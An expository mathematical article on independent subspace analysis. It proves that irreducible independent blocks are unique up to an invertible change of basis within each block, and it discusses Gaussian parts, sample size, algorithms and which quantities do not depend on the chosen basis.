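# Identifiability of independent subspace analysis: the subspaces are unique, the axes inside them are not

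## Independent components, independent subspaces and what identifiability means

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating mixtures. The data are several measurements made at once, each a weighted sum of hidden quantities, and the method looks for a linear change of coordinates that makes all the coordinates statistically independent. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) requires only that groups of coordinates be independent of each other, and the coordinates inside a group may depend on one another in any way. Both methods raise the question of whether two analysts who find such coordinates in the same data have found the same solution. For ISA, under conditions stated in later sections, they will agree on the subspaces that the groups span but may disagree about the axes inside them.

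The question matters to interpretability researchers, who study what the internal activity of neural networks represents. Some features of a network seem to occupy a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction, and people want to name individual directions inside those subspaces. Such a name may reflect an analyst's arbitrary choice of axes rather than a property of the network.

### The mixing model

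Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, start from a room in which two people speak at once and two microphones record them. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

In matrix notation this is X = AS. The vector S holds the hidden sources, X holds the measurements, and A is the mixing matrix. Each column of A lists how strongly one source enters each measurement.

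The basic model has as many measurements as sources, no noise, and variables with mean zero. It ignores the order of the samples and treats each one as a new draw of the random vector X. It also assumes that A is invertible, so the demixing matrix W = A⁻¹ recovers the sources as S = WX. In ICA, the analyst knows neither A nor S and has only the assumption that the sources are independent.

### Independence, correlation and whitening

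Two random variables are independent if the value of one carries no information about the other. Formally, their joint density is the product of their separate densities, p(s₁, s₂) = p₁(s₁)p₂(s₂). Then E[h₁(s₁)h₂(s₂)] = E[h₁(s₁)]E[h₂(s₂)] for any two functions h₁ and h₂, where E is the average. Zero correlation only requires this equation to hold for h₁(s₁) = s₁ and h₂(s₂) = s₂.

An example from Hyvärinen and Oja shows that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. A pair (y₁, y₂) takes each of the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4. The product y₁y₂ is always zero and both means are zero, so the correlation is zero. But y₁ and y₂ are dependent, because y₁ = 1 implies y₂ = 0. Their squares also show this, since the average of y₁²y₂² is 0, while independence would require 1/4.

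Correlations are easy to remove by whitening, a linear rescaling that gives the data zero mean and the identity matrix I as covariance. If the covariance matrix of X is VDVᵀ, with the eigenvectors in V and the eigenvalues in the diagonal matrix D, then VD^(−1/2)VᵀX is white. Suppose the sources also have unit variance (a harmless convention, for reasons given below). Then the mixing matrix Ã of the whitened data must satisfy ÃÃᵀ = I, which means it is orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so it can only turn or reflect the space; "rotation" here covers both. Whitening therefore reduces the number of free parameters in an n × n mixing matrix from n² to n(n − 1)/2. For two sources, this leaves one angle to find instead of four numbers.

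Two independent sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3 so that its variance is 1, together fill a square. Hyvärinen and Oja mix them with the matrix whose rows are (2, 3) and (2, 1), which turns the square into a parallelogram with edges along the columns (2, 2) and (3, 1). The measurements now have variances 13 and 5 and covariance 7. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a tilted one, so the analyst still has to find only the angle of the tilt.

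Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, cannot determine that angle. As Comon (1994) put it in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, PCA imposes independence only up to second order, that is, on variances and covariances, and any rotation of white data is still white. Full independence is a stronger condition, and De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, credit it with removing the rotational freedom of PCA. If the analyst's axes for the tilted square are 45 degrees off, the square stands on its corner, and a large value on one axis forces a small value on the other. The average of the product of the squared coordinates is then 0.4, whereas independence requires 1.

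### Identifiability

A model is identifiable if only one combination of mixing matrix and source distribution could have produced the distribution of X. If several combinations could have produced it, but all of them differ only by a known set of transformations, the model is identifiable up to those transformations. Identifiability does not depend on sample size or computing power, because no amount of data can distinguish combinations that give the same distribution. Theis (2006) explains in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* that this matters in practice because nobody can compare an algorithm's output with any other solution without knowing how many solutions the problem has.

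ICA has some ambiguities that no method can remove. If a source is multiplied by five and its column of A is divided by five, X stays the same. We can therefore fix every source at unit variance without loss of generality, though the signs remain undetermined. The order of the sources is also undetermined, because X is a sum with one term per source, and the terms can be added in any order. Both ambiguities appear in X = AS = (AP⁻¹Λ⁻¹)(ΛPS), where P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the coordinates, and Λ is an invertible diagonal matrix, which rescales them.

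With Gaussian sources there is much more freedom than this. Let S₁ and S₂ be jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by any angle θ:

Y₁ = cos θ · S₁ + sin θ · S₂
Y₂ = −sin θ · S₁ + cos θ · S₂

The covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So for every θ, Y₁ and Y₂ are as good a pair of independent sources as S₁ and S₂. The cloud of points is round, so we can't recover the directions of the columns of A from it.

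Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, expresses the same fact in terms of mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. Under linear transformations, mutual information splits into a term for the correlation of the components and a term for their non-Gaussianity. After whitening removes the correlation, rotation angles can be distinguished only by the non-Gaussianity of the components, which is zero for two Gaussians.

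### Comon's theorem

The classical result is that independent sources are identifiable up to order and scale if none is constant and at most one is Gaussian. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* credits this result to Comon's 1994 paper, while Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, date it to 1992 and give a proof.

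An analyst who applies an invertible demixing matrix W obtains Y = WX = MS, where M = WA. By the theorem, the coordinates of Y are independent exactly when M = ΛP, meaning that each output is a single rescaled source. Pairwise independence of the outputs is enough to guarantee this form.

The proof rests on a fact that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich published separately in 1953. Form two weighted sums of the same independent variables. If the two sums are independent of each other, then every variable that appears in both of them is Gaussian or constant. The argument uses the characteristic function of a variable u, E[exp(iωu)], which determines its distribution. Independence of the two sums turns the logarithms of these functions into an equation of the form

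g₁(ω₁) + g₂(ω₂) = Σ fᵢ(aᵢω₁ + bᵢω₂),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights of variable i in the two sums. The left side has no term that mixes ω₁ with ω₂, so on the right all such terms must cancel. Provided no two variables enter the sums in the same proportion (a case that needs a small extra step), only polynomials manage this. And by a theorem of Marcinkiewicz the only variables whose characteristic function is the exponential of a polynomial are constants and Gaussians.

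With two sources, M is a 2 × 2 orthogonal matrix after whitening, so it either has no zero entries or has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column. If it has no zeros, both sources appear in both outputs, and independent outputs would make both sources Gaussian, which the theorem rules out. So each output is one source, up to sign. A single Gaussian source can be allowed because an orthogonal matrix cannot mix one source without mixing a second. The same argument holds for any number of sources. If M does more than reorder the sources and flip their signs, at least two of its columns have two or more nonzero entries, and the corresponding sources would all have to be Gaussian.

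### From coordinates to blocks

Comon's result is simpler to state using the lines spanned by the columns of A instead of the columns themselves. Rescaling a column does not change its line, so the ambiguity of scale disappears. In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) showed that the ICA model is uniquely identifiable when described by these one-dimensional subspaces. He then allowed the subspaces to have more dimensions, which introduced what is now called ISA. As an example, he decomposed heart recordings from a pregnant woman into a two-dimensional component for the mother and a one-dimensional component for the foetus.

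The equation is still X = AS, but S now consists of blocks S¹, …, Sᴹ. The blocks are independent of one another, but coordinates within a block may be dependent. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, adapt the cocktail party example so that several groups of people talk about unrelated topics, while the speakers within each group respond to one another. The columns of A that belong to a block span its subspace. If every block has one coordinate, the model reduces to ICA.

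Blocks bring a new freedom. Write Aₘ for the columns of block m and let B be any invertible matrix of the block's size. Then

AₘSᵐ = (AₘB⁻¹)(BSᵐ),

so the analyst may replace the sources of the block by BSᵐ and its columns by AₘB⁻¹ without changing X. The new sources are still independent of all the other blocks, because they are functions of the old ones. The new columns are combinations of the old ones and span the same subspace. Whitening narrows the choice of B, since BSᵐ must again have identity covariance and this forces BBᵀ = I. What remains, as Szabó and colleagues note, is an orthogonal transformation within each subspace, together with the order of the subspaces.

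These transformations always give another solution. It is harder to show that no others do, and *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof for blocks that no invertible linear map splits into independent parts.

### A disc and a line

A small example shows what ISA can and cannot find. Let (S₁, S₂) be a point drawn uniformly from a disc of radius 2, and let S₃ be uniform between −√3 and √3, independent of (S₁, S₂). Each coordinate has unit variance, and the points (S₁, S₂, S₃) fill a solid cylinder.

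S₁ and S₂ are uncorrelated, by symmetry, but they are dependent, because S₂ has to be close to 0 when S₁ is close to 2. The average of S₁²S₂² is 2/3, but it would be 1 if they were independent. Since the disc is round, this average is the same for every pair of perpendicular axes through its centre, and axes that are not perpendicular give correlated coordinates. So no choice of axes gives two independent coordinates, and Comon's theorem does not apply to this S.

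Mixing shears and stretches the cylinder, and whitening restores its shape but leaves it pointing in an unknown direction. The analyst has to propose a line for the single number and a plane for the pair. The two must be perpendicular, because independent parts are uncorrelated and the data are white. Suppose the proposed line leans away from the true axis of the cylinder by an angle α. The coordinate along it is

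Y = cos α · S₃ + sin α · U,

where U is the coordinate of the disc in the direction of the lean. Let V be the disc coordinate at right angles to U. The direction of V is perpendicular to the proposed line and therefore lies in the proposed plane, so a correct proposal would make Y and V independent and the average of Y²V² equal to 1. In fact

E[Y²V²] = cos²α · E[S₃²]E[V²] + sin²α · E[U²V²] = cos²α + (2/3) sin²α = 1 − (1/3) sin²α.

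This equals 1 only if sin α = 0, when the proposed line is the true one. At a lean of 30 degrees the average has already dropped to about 0.92, and enough samples will show the difference. The plane is then settled as well, because it is whatever lies perpendicular to the line. (The calculation uses nothing about S₃ except its mean, its variance and its independence from the disc, so a Gaussian S₃ would do just as well.)

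Rotating the axes of the plane by an angle θ, while keeping the line fixed, replaces S₁ with cos θ · S₁ + sin θ · S₂ and S₂ with −sin θ · S₁ + cos θ · S₂. The new pair is still independent of S₃. The mutual information between the plane and the line is H(plane) + H(line) − H(all three), where H is the entropy, and the rotation changes none of these terms. An algorithm that searches for independent blocks by minimising this quantity, as Szabó and colleagues describe, therefore gives every θ the same score.

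For the disc, the rotated pair has exactly the same distribution as the original, so no statistic could find the axes. Most blocks are less symmetrical. In *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2006) mixed fifty two-dimensional sources, each distributed uniformly over the shape of an English or Greek letter, into a hundred measurements. From 30,000 samples, their algorithm separated the letters with an average error of 0.58%, where 0% is a perfect separation of the blocks and 100% is the worst possible. The recovered letters were legible, but in a different order and rotated by various angles. A rotated letter has a different distribution from an upright one, so someone who knows the alphabet can turn it upright, but independence can't identify the original angle because the fifty sources are equally independent at every angle.

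## The uniqueness theorem and its proof

Independence between blocks is too weak a requirement to single out a decomposition. As *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* points out, X itself always meets it, because treating the whole of X as one block leaves no second block for it to depend on. The disc and the line of the previous section are two independent blocks, but the solid cylinder they form is also an acceptable answer if three-dimensional blocks are allowed. With fifty letters, an analyst could merge any of them into larger blocks, and the blocks would still be independent. A uniqueness theorem therefore needs blocks that are as small as possible.

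### Irreducible blocks

In 2006, Theis defined an independent component of a random vector X as a random vector Y for which some invertible linear map turns X into a pair (Y, Z) with Y and Z independent. A random vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension. An ISA of X is an invertible matrix W for which WX consists of independent, irreducible blocks. Every X has an ISA, because we can keep splitting blocks until none can be split further, and the dimension of X limits the number of splits.

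A block is irreducible if no change of basis splits it into independent parts, so dependence between its coordinates in one basis is not enough. The coordinates of a square standing on its corner are dependent, but rotating the square by 45 degrees makes them independent, so the square is reducible. The disc is irreducible because its coordinates are dependent in every basis. Irreducibility is hard to test on data because the condition covers every possible change of basis.

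Theis's definition required only pairwise independence of the blocks, and the 2007 paper changed this to mutual independence. To see the difference, let s₁ and s₂ be independent random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let s₃ = s₁s₂. Any two of the three are independent, so under the pairwise definition they form three blocks of dimension one. But any two determine the third, and the vector (s₁, s₂, s₃) takes four equally likely values at the corners of a tetrahedron. No linear map splits these four points into two independent parts, so the whole vector is also a single irreducible block. Both decompositions satisfy the pairwise definition, but only the single block satisfies the mutual one.

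### Statement of the theorem

Suppose X has a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component. Let S¹, …, Sᴹ and Y¹, …, Yᴸ be two decompositions of X into mutually independent, irreducible blocks. Then L = M, and the blocks can be reordered so that each Yᵐ equals BₘSᵐ for some invertible matrix Bₘ.

If both decompositions list their blocks by size, only blocks of equal size can trade places. If the data and the blocks are white, every Bₘ is orthogonal. Theis stated the theorem with a short outline of a proof, and *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* restated it with a longer one. The journal version, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012), proves uniqueness for random vectors with finite covariance and bases an algorithm on the proof.

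The condition on Gaussians rules out only a Gaussian coordinate that is independent of everything else, so a block may contain a Gaussian coordinate that depends on the rest of the block. For example, if Z is Gaussian, the pair (Z, Z² − 1) lies on a parabola. The pair is irreducible, and the theorem applies to it.

A second version of the theorem drops this condition. If X has several independent Gaussian coordinates, the theorem treats them together as one additional block. The data determine the non-Gaussian blocks as before and also the subspace of the Gaussian part, but any invertible map inside that subspace gives another solution. The Gaussian part can be split into independent single coordinates in infinitely many ways, so it is not irreducible. With exactly one Gaussian coordinate, the Gaussian part is a line, and only the scale along it is undetermined. This agrees with Comon's theorem,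 which allows one Gaussian source.

### The map between two solutions

The proof compares an irreducible solution with any other way of splitting the data in two. Whiten the data and scale both solutions so that they are white as well. Let S = (S¹, …, Sᴹ) be the irreducible solution, and let Y = (Y¹, Y²) be a split into two independent parts, which may themselves be reducible. Both are invertible linear functions of X, so Y = QS for some matrix Q. Since both are white, Q is orthogonal. Now cut Q into submatrices that match the blocks:

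Y¹ = Σₘ Q₁ₘSᵐ
Y² = Σₘ Q₂ₘSᵐ

The main step is a splitting lemma. If Y¹ and Y² are independent, then for every irreducible block m, either Q₁ₘ or Q₂ₘ is zero, so the whole block ends up in either Y¹ or Y².

To prove this, we take one block of dimension d and set P = Q₁ₘᵀQ₁ₘ. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, so Q₂ₘᵀQ₂ₘ = I − P. If e is a unit vector in the block, Q sends it to a unit vector, and eᵀPe is the share of that image's squared length that falls in Y¹. The matrix P is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. Their eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Q sends an eigenvector entirely to Y¹ if its eigenvalue is 1 and entirely to Y² if its eigenvalue is 0. We call an eigenvector shared if its eigenvalue lies strictly between 0 and 1.

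The rank of Q₁ₘ is the number of eigenvalues above 0, and the rank of Q₂ₘ is the number below 1. Their sum is therefore d plus the number of shared eigenvectors. Suppose neither submatrix is zero. Then the ranks either sum to d, with no shared eigenvectors, or exceed d, with at least one.

### If the ranks add up, the block was reducible

Since Q is orthogonal, S = QᵀY, and for our block this reads

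Sᵐ = Q₁ₘᵀY¹ + Q₂ₘᵀY².

Let r₁ and r₂ be the two ranks, with r₁ + r₂ = d. There are d − r₁ = r₂ linearly independent vectors v with vᵀQ₁ₘᵀ = 0, and r₁ linearly independent vectors v with vᵀQ₂ₘᵀ = 0. No nonzero v satisfies both equations, because vᵀSᵐ would then always be zero, which is impossible since Sᵐ is white. So the d vectors together are linearly independent, and the matrix T with these vectors as its rows is invertible.

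The first r₂ coordinates of TSᵐ contain nothing from Y¹, and the other r₁ contain nothing from Y². Since Y¹ and Y² are independent, T splits the block into two independent parts, which contradicts irreducibility. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* gives this part of the proof in full.

For example, if one analyst treats the square's two independent uniform sources as a single block, another can put the first source in Y¹ and the second in Y². Both submatrices then have rank one, the ranks add up to two, and T recovers the two sources.

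### Shared directions: the case of two scalars

If the ranks sum to more than d, the proof has to show that the shared directions are Gaussian. The simplest case is a one-dimensional source that enters both Y¹ and Y². Each rank is then 1, so the ranks sum to 2, while d is 1. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, a variable that enters two independent sums must be Gaussian or constant.

For two white, independent sources and a rotation by θ, the proof takes a few lines. Let

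Y₁ = cos θ · S₁ + sin θ · S₂
Y₂ = −sin θ · S₁ + cos θ · S₂

and suppose that Y₁ and Y₂ are independent. Write ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of S₁ and S₂. They exist near the origin, where characteristic functions are close to 1. Independence of the sources and of the outputs gives

ψ₁(a cos θ − b sin θ) + ψ₂(a sin θ + b cos θ) = g₁(a) + g₂(b)

for small a and b, where g₁ and g₂ belong to Y₁ and Y₂. Differentiate once with respect to a and once with respect to b. The right side disappears, and what remains is

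sin θ cos θ · [ψ₂″(u₂) − ψ₁″(u₁)] = 0,

where u₁ and u₂ are the arguments of ψ₁ and ψ₂. If θ is not a multiple of 90 degrees, the bracket must be zero. But u₁ and u₂ can vary independently of each other, so ψ₁″ and ψ₂″ must equal the same constant. At the origin ψ″ is minus the variance, which is −1. With mean zero this gives ψ₁(u) = ψ₂(u) = −u²/2, the logarithm of a Gaussian characteristic function.

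The general theorem allows any number of sources and does not assume a finite variance, so its proof cannot rely on derivatives. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) gives a proof that uses differences instead. The proof shifts a and b by small amounts that leave the argument of the last source's function unchanged, then subtracts the old equation from the new one. This removes the last source and replaces every other function with a difference between two of its values. Repeating the step removes the sources one by one until a single function is left. Two more shifts, one in a alone and one in b alone, remove the right side. With n sources, the remaining function's differences of order n + 1 are zero, so it is a polynomial of degree at most n. No shift can separate two sources that enter both sums in the same proportion, so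 the proof treats them as one variable and uses a theorem of Cramér, by which independent variables with a Gaussian sum are all Gaussian.

It remains to explain why the polynomial can only have degree two. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives a recent self-contained proof of this theorem of Marcinkiewicz. If the characteristic function φ of a variable Y equals exp(g) near the origin, with g a polynomial, then φ extends to complex arguments and still equals exp(g) there. The definition of φ as an average gives

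|φ(x + iy)| ≤ E[exp(−yY)] = φ(iy),

so on every horizontal line in the complex plane |φ| is largest on the imaginary axis. But if g has degree n, then |exp(g)| grows fastest along n equally spaced directions from the origin. The inequality allows only two such directions, straight up and straight down, so n cannot be 3 or more.

### Shared directions in a block

For blocks, the argument starts in the same way. Let φₘ be the characteristic function of Sᵐ, and let Hₘ be the matrix of second derivatives of its logarithm. Finite covariance guarantees that Hₘ exists near the origin, and Hₘ(0) = −I because the block is white. Differentiating the independence equation once with respect to the arguments of Y¹ and once with respect to those of Y² gives

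Σₘ Q₁ₘ Hₘ(uₘ) Q₂ₘᵀ = 0.

As Q is invertible, the arguments u₁, …, u_M can vary independently of one another. Each term of the sum must therefore be constant, and equal to its value at the origin:

Q₁ₘ [Hₘ(u) + I] Q₂ₘᵀ = 0.

Let e and f be shared eigenvectors of P with eigenvalues λ and μ. Multiplying from the left by eᵀQ₁ₘᵀ and from the right by Q₂ₘf turns this into

λ(1 − μ) · eᵀ[Hₘ(u) + I]f = 0.

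Since λ(1 − μ) is not zero, the second derivatives along the shared directions are those of a Gaussian. Near the origin along these directions, φₘ(u) = exp(−|u|²/2). Marcinkiewicz's theorem requires this formula only near the origin, and it implies that the part of the block along the shared directions is Gaussian.

A Gaussian coordinate alone would not be a contradiction, so we still need to show that this Gaussian part is independent of the rest of the block. The same derivatives show that φₘ factorises near the origin, but this doesn't prove independence, because two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree near the origin and differ further away, as in a classical example that Forré recalls.

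An identity that holds everywhere closes the gap. In the equation that expresses the independence of Y¹ and Y², choose the arguments Q₁ₘu and Q₂ₘu. Since the columns of Q are perpendicular, all other blocks drop out on one side, and the result is

φₘ(u) = φₘ(Pu) · φₘ(u − Pu) · R(u).

Here R(u) is a product of factors |φⱼ(Q₁ⱼᵀQ₁ₘu)|² from the other blocks j. Write u = p + q + s, where p lies in the directions that go to Y¹, q in those that go to Y², and s in the shared ones. Then Pp = p and Pq = 0, and R depends only on s. With q = 0 the identity becomes

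φₘ(p + s) = φₘ(p + Ps) · K(s), where K(s) = φₘ(s − Ps) · R(s).

Now apply the same identity to φₘ(p + Ps), then to φₘ(p + P²s), and so on. All the shared eigenvalues are below 1, so Pⁿs shrinks to zero and the first factor tends to φₘ(p). The product of the K factors does not involve p. Setting p = 0 shows that it tends to φₘ(s). Therefore φₘ(p + s) = φₘ(p) · φₘ(s) for all p and s, however large. The same reasoning gives φₘ(q + s) = φₘ(q) · φₘ(s). Substituting both into the original identity yields

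φₘ(p + q + s) = φₘ(p) · φₘ(q) · φₘ(s).

So the part that goes to Y¹, the part that goes to Y² and the shared part are independent. Because the block is irreducible, only one of these parts can be nonzero. If it is the shared part, the whole block is Gaussian, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. The block therefore goes entirely to Y¹ or entirely to Y², which proves the splitting lemma.

### From one split to the whole decomposition

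Let Y¹, …, Yᴸ be a second irreducible decomposition. If we group all the blocks except Y¹ into one vector, we have two independent parts, so by the lemma Y¹ consists of whole blocks of S, up to an invertible map. Two or more blocks would make Y¹ reducible, so there is exactly one. We then remove the matching pair and repeat the argument with the remaining blocks. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* carries out this step by always starting with the smallest remaining block.

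The conference papers did not give the difficult part of the proof in full. Theis reduced his theorem, through a chain of lemmas, to the case of an irreducible block mixed with a smaller one. He said the last step follows from a factorisation of the characteristic function, but did not write it out. The 2007 paper states as a lemma that ranks greater than d imply a Gaussian component, and refers to earlier ideas of Theis for the proof.

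### The Gaussian part

To include Gaussians, we also need the Gaussian subspace to be unique. *Uniqueness of non-gaussian subspace analysis*, by Theis and Kawanabe, proves that it is, provided that the Gaussian part is as large as possible. To see why this condition is necessary, suppose X has three independent coordinates, one uniform and two Gaussian, and we look for a two-dimensional signal and one-dimensional Gaussian noise. The signal could then be the uniform coordinate together with any nonzero linear combination of the Gaussians. If the noise includes both Gaussians, the signal can only be the uniform coordinate.

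Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011), in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction*, proved that when there is some Gaussian noise and some signal, the two subspaces are unique if and only if the signal has the smallest possible dimension, which they call the essential dimension of X. Equivalently, the signal must have no Gaussian independent component.

Their proof also starts from second derivatives. It multiplies the equations by the characteristic function so that they make sense even where that function is zero, and concludes that a certain coordinate is Gaussian and independent of the rest. They derive this locally, then extend it to the whole space by continuity. This step has a gap, because continuity does not extend the conclusion across a region where the characteristic function vanishes. For example, let Z be a standard Gaussian, and let V have the density τ(v)(1 +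 cos(3v + z)) when Z = z, where τ(v) is proportional to (sin(v/4)/v)⁴. The two variables are uncorrelated and satisfy the differential equations everywhere, but V depends on Z.

The theorem still holds, because the repetition argument above proves it too. Suppose two white solutions each consist of a signal and Gaussian noise, and neither signal has a Gaussian independent component. If we treat the first signal as the block and the second solution as the split, the block falls into three independent parts. The shared part is Gaussian, and so is the part that goes to the second noise, because it is a linear function of Gaussian noise. The first signal has no Gaussian independent component, so both parts must be absent and the first signal lies entirely within the second. Exchanging the two solutions shows that the signals occupy the same subspace, and the noise fills the perpendicular subspace.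 The theorem for irreducible blocks then applies to the signal alone.

### The sizes of the blocks

The analyst does not have to know the block sizes in advance, because any two irreducible decompositions consist of the same blocks up to invertible maps and so have the same block sizes. Gutch and Theis regard this as an advantage over PCA, since the subspace dimensions are meaningful in themselves. The same holds for the essential dimension. Theis and colleagues estimated it by counting how many directions look less Gaussian than purely Gaussian data of the same size would. In seven kinds of synthetic mixture with 100 runs each, their estimate was never off by more than one.

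Earlier results assumed that all blocks have the same size k. Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis*, proved uniqueness for groups of sources using Ghurye and Olkin's vector version of the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. By that theorem, if two independent sums contain the same random vector, multiplied by an invertible matrix in each sum, the vector must be Gaussian. The difficulty is that a nonzero matrix, unlike a nonzero scalar, can be singular. Garrote-López and Stephenson explain that a singular matrix forces at most some combinations of the vector's coordinates to be Gaussian, leaving the rest of its distribution partly arbitrary.

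Fixing the block sizes in advance can make the solution non-unique. Suppose the sources are four independent, non-Gaussian scalars and the analyst asks for blocks of size two. Then {s₁, s₂} and {s₃, s₄} are independent blocks, but so are {s₁, s₃} and {s₂, s₄}, or {s₁, s₄} and {s₂, s₃}. The matrix that maps the first pairing to the second swaps s₂ with s₃, and if it is partitioned into four 2 × 2 submatrices, each has rank one. A theorem by Garrote-López and Stephenson excludes such cases by requiring every k × k submatrix in the partition to be either invertible or zero. An analyst can't check this condition in advance, because the matrix links the known solution to an unknown one. Irreducibility is a condition on the blocks themselves, and here it rules out all three pairings and leaves four blocks of size one.

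There may also be no single block size k that fits the data. The cylinder, for example, has one block of size two and one of size one. An algorithm that requires a fixed k will still return groups that are as independent as it can make them, but Theis warns that the result then depends on the algorithm and on its measure of independence.

*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) also uses irreducible blocks, but for nonlinear mixtures in which some sources are scalars and others form irreducible blocks. Under its assumptions, the blocks are identifiable up to their order and an invertible, possibly nonlinear transformation within each block.

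### A cube and a disc

Before the proof, *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* reports a numerical experiment. The sources were a point on the edges of a three-dimensional wireframe cube and a point in a solid disc. The authors drew 10,000 samples and mixed them with 200,000 random orthogonal matrices. For each matrix they measured two quantities:

- how far the matrix was from the true block structure, as the sum of its squared entries outside the 3 × 3 and 2 × 2 blocks;
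- how dependent the first three mixed coordinates were on the last two, as a sum of squared fourth-order cross-cumulants, which are averages of products of four coordinates, corrected so that they vanish for independent variables.

If the blocks are unique, the dependence should be smallest where the distance from the block structure is zero. The plot showed a minimum there, but also at distances 2 and 4. The best matrix near distance 2 had a dependence of 0.0107, lower than the 0.0135 of the best matrix near the true structure. The best matrix near distance 4 had 0.0285. An analyst who took the lowest value from the 200,000 trials would have chosen a wrong decomposition.

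The authors then searched more closely around each of the three by applying small random rotations, keeping only those that lowered the dependence, for 20,000 steps at each of three step sizes.

| Distance from the true block structure | Dependence after random sampling | Dependence after local search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0135 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.0107 | 0.0055 |
| 4 | 0.0285 | 0.0053 |

Only the true structure came close to zero. The other two minima were near-permutations that swap one or two coordinates of the disc for coordinates of the cube.

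The order before the local search was probably misleading because 200,000 random matrices cover the possible rotations too thinly. A rotation in five dimensions has ten free angles. Three only turn the cube and one only turns the disc, so a random matrix has to get the other six right at once to match the true structure. The values depend on the scale of the data, so 0.0055 is informative only in comparison with 0.0002. The experiment used one pair of shapes and one measure of dependence, so it illustrates the theorem but adds little support beyond the proof.

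### Finite samples and algorithms

The theorem concerns the exact distribution of X, but an analyst has only a finite sample, in which even truly independent blocks show some dependence by chance. An analyst who required exact independence would therefore have to report all of X as one block. For this reason, Theis calls his theorem an asymptotic result, and his algorithm ignores dependence below a threshold that the user must choose. The 2007 paper states that the true sources should emerge given enough samples, but leaves the proof to future work.

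Finding the unique axes can require a great many samples when the sources are almost Gaussian. Suppose two independent sources have unit variance and an excess kurtosis of 0.01, meaning that their average fourth power is 3.01 rather than the Gaussian value of 3. The theorem guarantees that their axes are unique. If an analyst's axes are off by 45 degrees, the worst possible error, the average of Y₁²Y₂² is 1.005, compared with 1 for the correct axes. With N samples, the standard error of this average is about √(8/N), so it takes 320,000 samples for the difference to be as large as one standard error.

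The theorem also does not guarantee that an algorithm will find the unique solution. In the cube-and-disc experiment, the searches that started near the two false minima were still there after 60,000 steps. An algorithm that accepts only improvements can also end at such a minimum, where the blocks are nearly independent but mix coordinates of the cube with those of the disc.

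## What a change of basis inside a subspace alters and what it leaves alone

Even with unlimited data and a perfect algorithm, the analyst would have to choose an invertible matrix Bₘ for each block. By the uniqueness theorem, only this choice and the order of the blocks remain free. Some statements about a recovered block are true for every choice of Bₘ, but others are true only in the basis the analyst used, and it isn't always obvious which are which.

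### The contribution and the projector

Let Aₘ be the columns of the mixing matrix that belong to block m, and let Wₘ be the matching rows of the demixing matrix. Because WA = I, these satisfy

WₘAₘ = I, and WₘAₖ = 0 for every other block k.

A change of basis in block m makes three replacements at once:

Sᵐ → BₘSᵐ
Aₘ → AₘBₘ⁻¹
Wₘ → BₘWₘ

Block m's contribution to the observation X is Xᵐ = AₘSᵐ. The first two replacements leave X, Xᵐ and the span of Aₘ unchanged, as shown in the first section.

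The projector Pₘ = AₘWₘ is also unchanged, because AₘBₘ⁻¹BₘWₘ = AₘWₘ. It extracts block m's contribution from an observation, Xᵐ = PₘX, and the projectors of all the blocks sum to the identity matrix. *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Lahat, 2012) uses projectors throughout its error analysis to avoid quantities that depend on an arbitrary basis.

As an example, take the cylinder from the first section, with S₁ and S₂ in the disc and S₃ on the line, and shear it so that

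X = (S₁ + S₃, S₂, S₃).

The disc now spans the horizontal plane, and the line points along (1, 0, 1). The projector onto the plane sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁ − x₃, x₂, 0), and the projector onto the line sends it to (x₃, 0, x₃). For the observation (2, 1, 1), the disc contributes (1, 1, 0) and the line contributes (1, 0, 1). If the analyst turns the disc's axes by 45 degrees, its coordinates change from (1, 1) to (√2, 0). The disc's contribution is still (1, 1, 0), because the new first column is (1, 1, 0)/√2 and its coefficient is √2.

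The projector depends on the other blocks as well as on the plane. Dropping a perpendicular from (2, 1, 1) to the plane gives (2, 1, 0), which still includes part of the line's contribution. Lahat therefore distinguishes the oblique projector, which removes the other blocks, from the orthogonal projector, which drops a perpendicular. Neither depends on the basis. In whitened data the subspaces are perpendicular, so the two projectors are the same.

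The freedom to change basis inside a subspace also appears in the equations for estimating the blocks. Lahat derives the conditions for a maximum-likelihood estimate in a model where the covariances of the sources vary between stretches of the data. These conditions require a certain weighted average over the stretches to be zero for any two different blocks. When a block is paired with itself, the corresponding average is the identity matrix in every basis, so that condition imposes no constraint.

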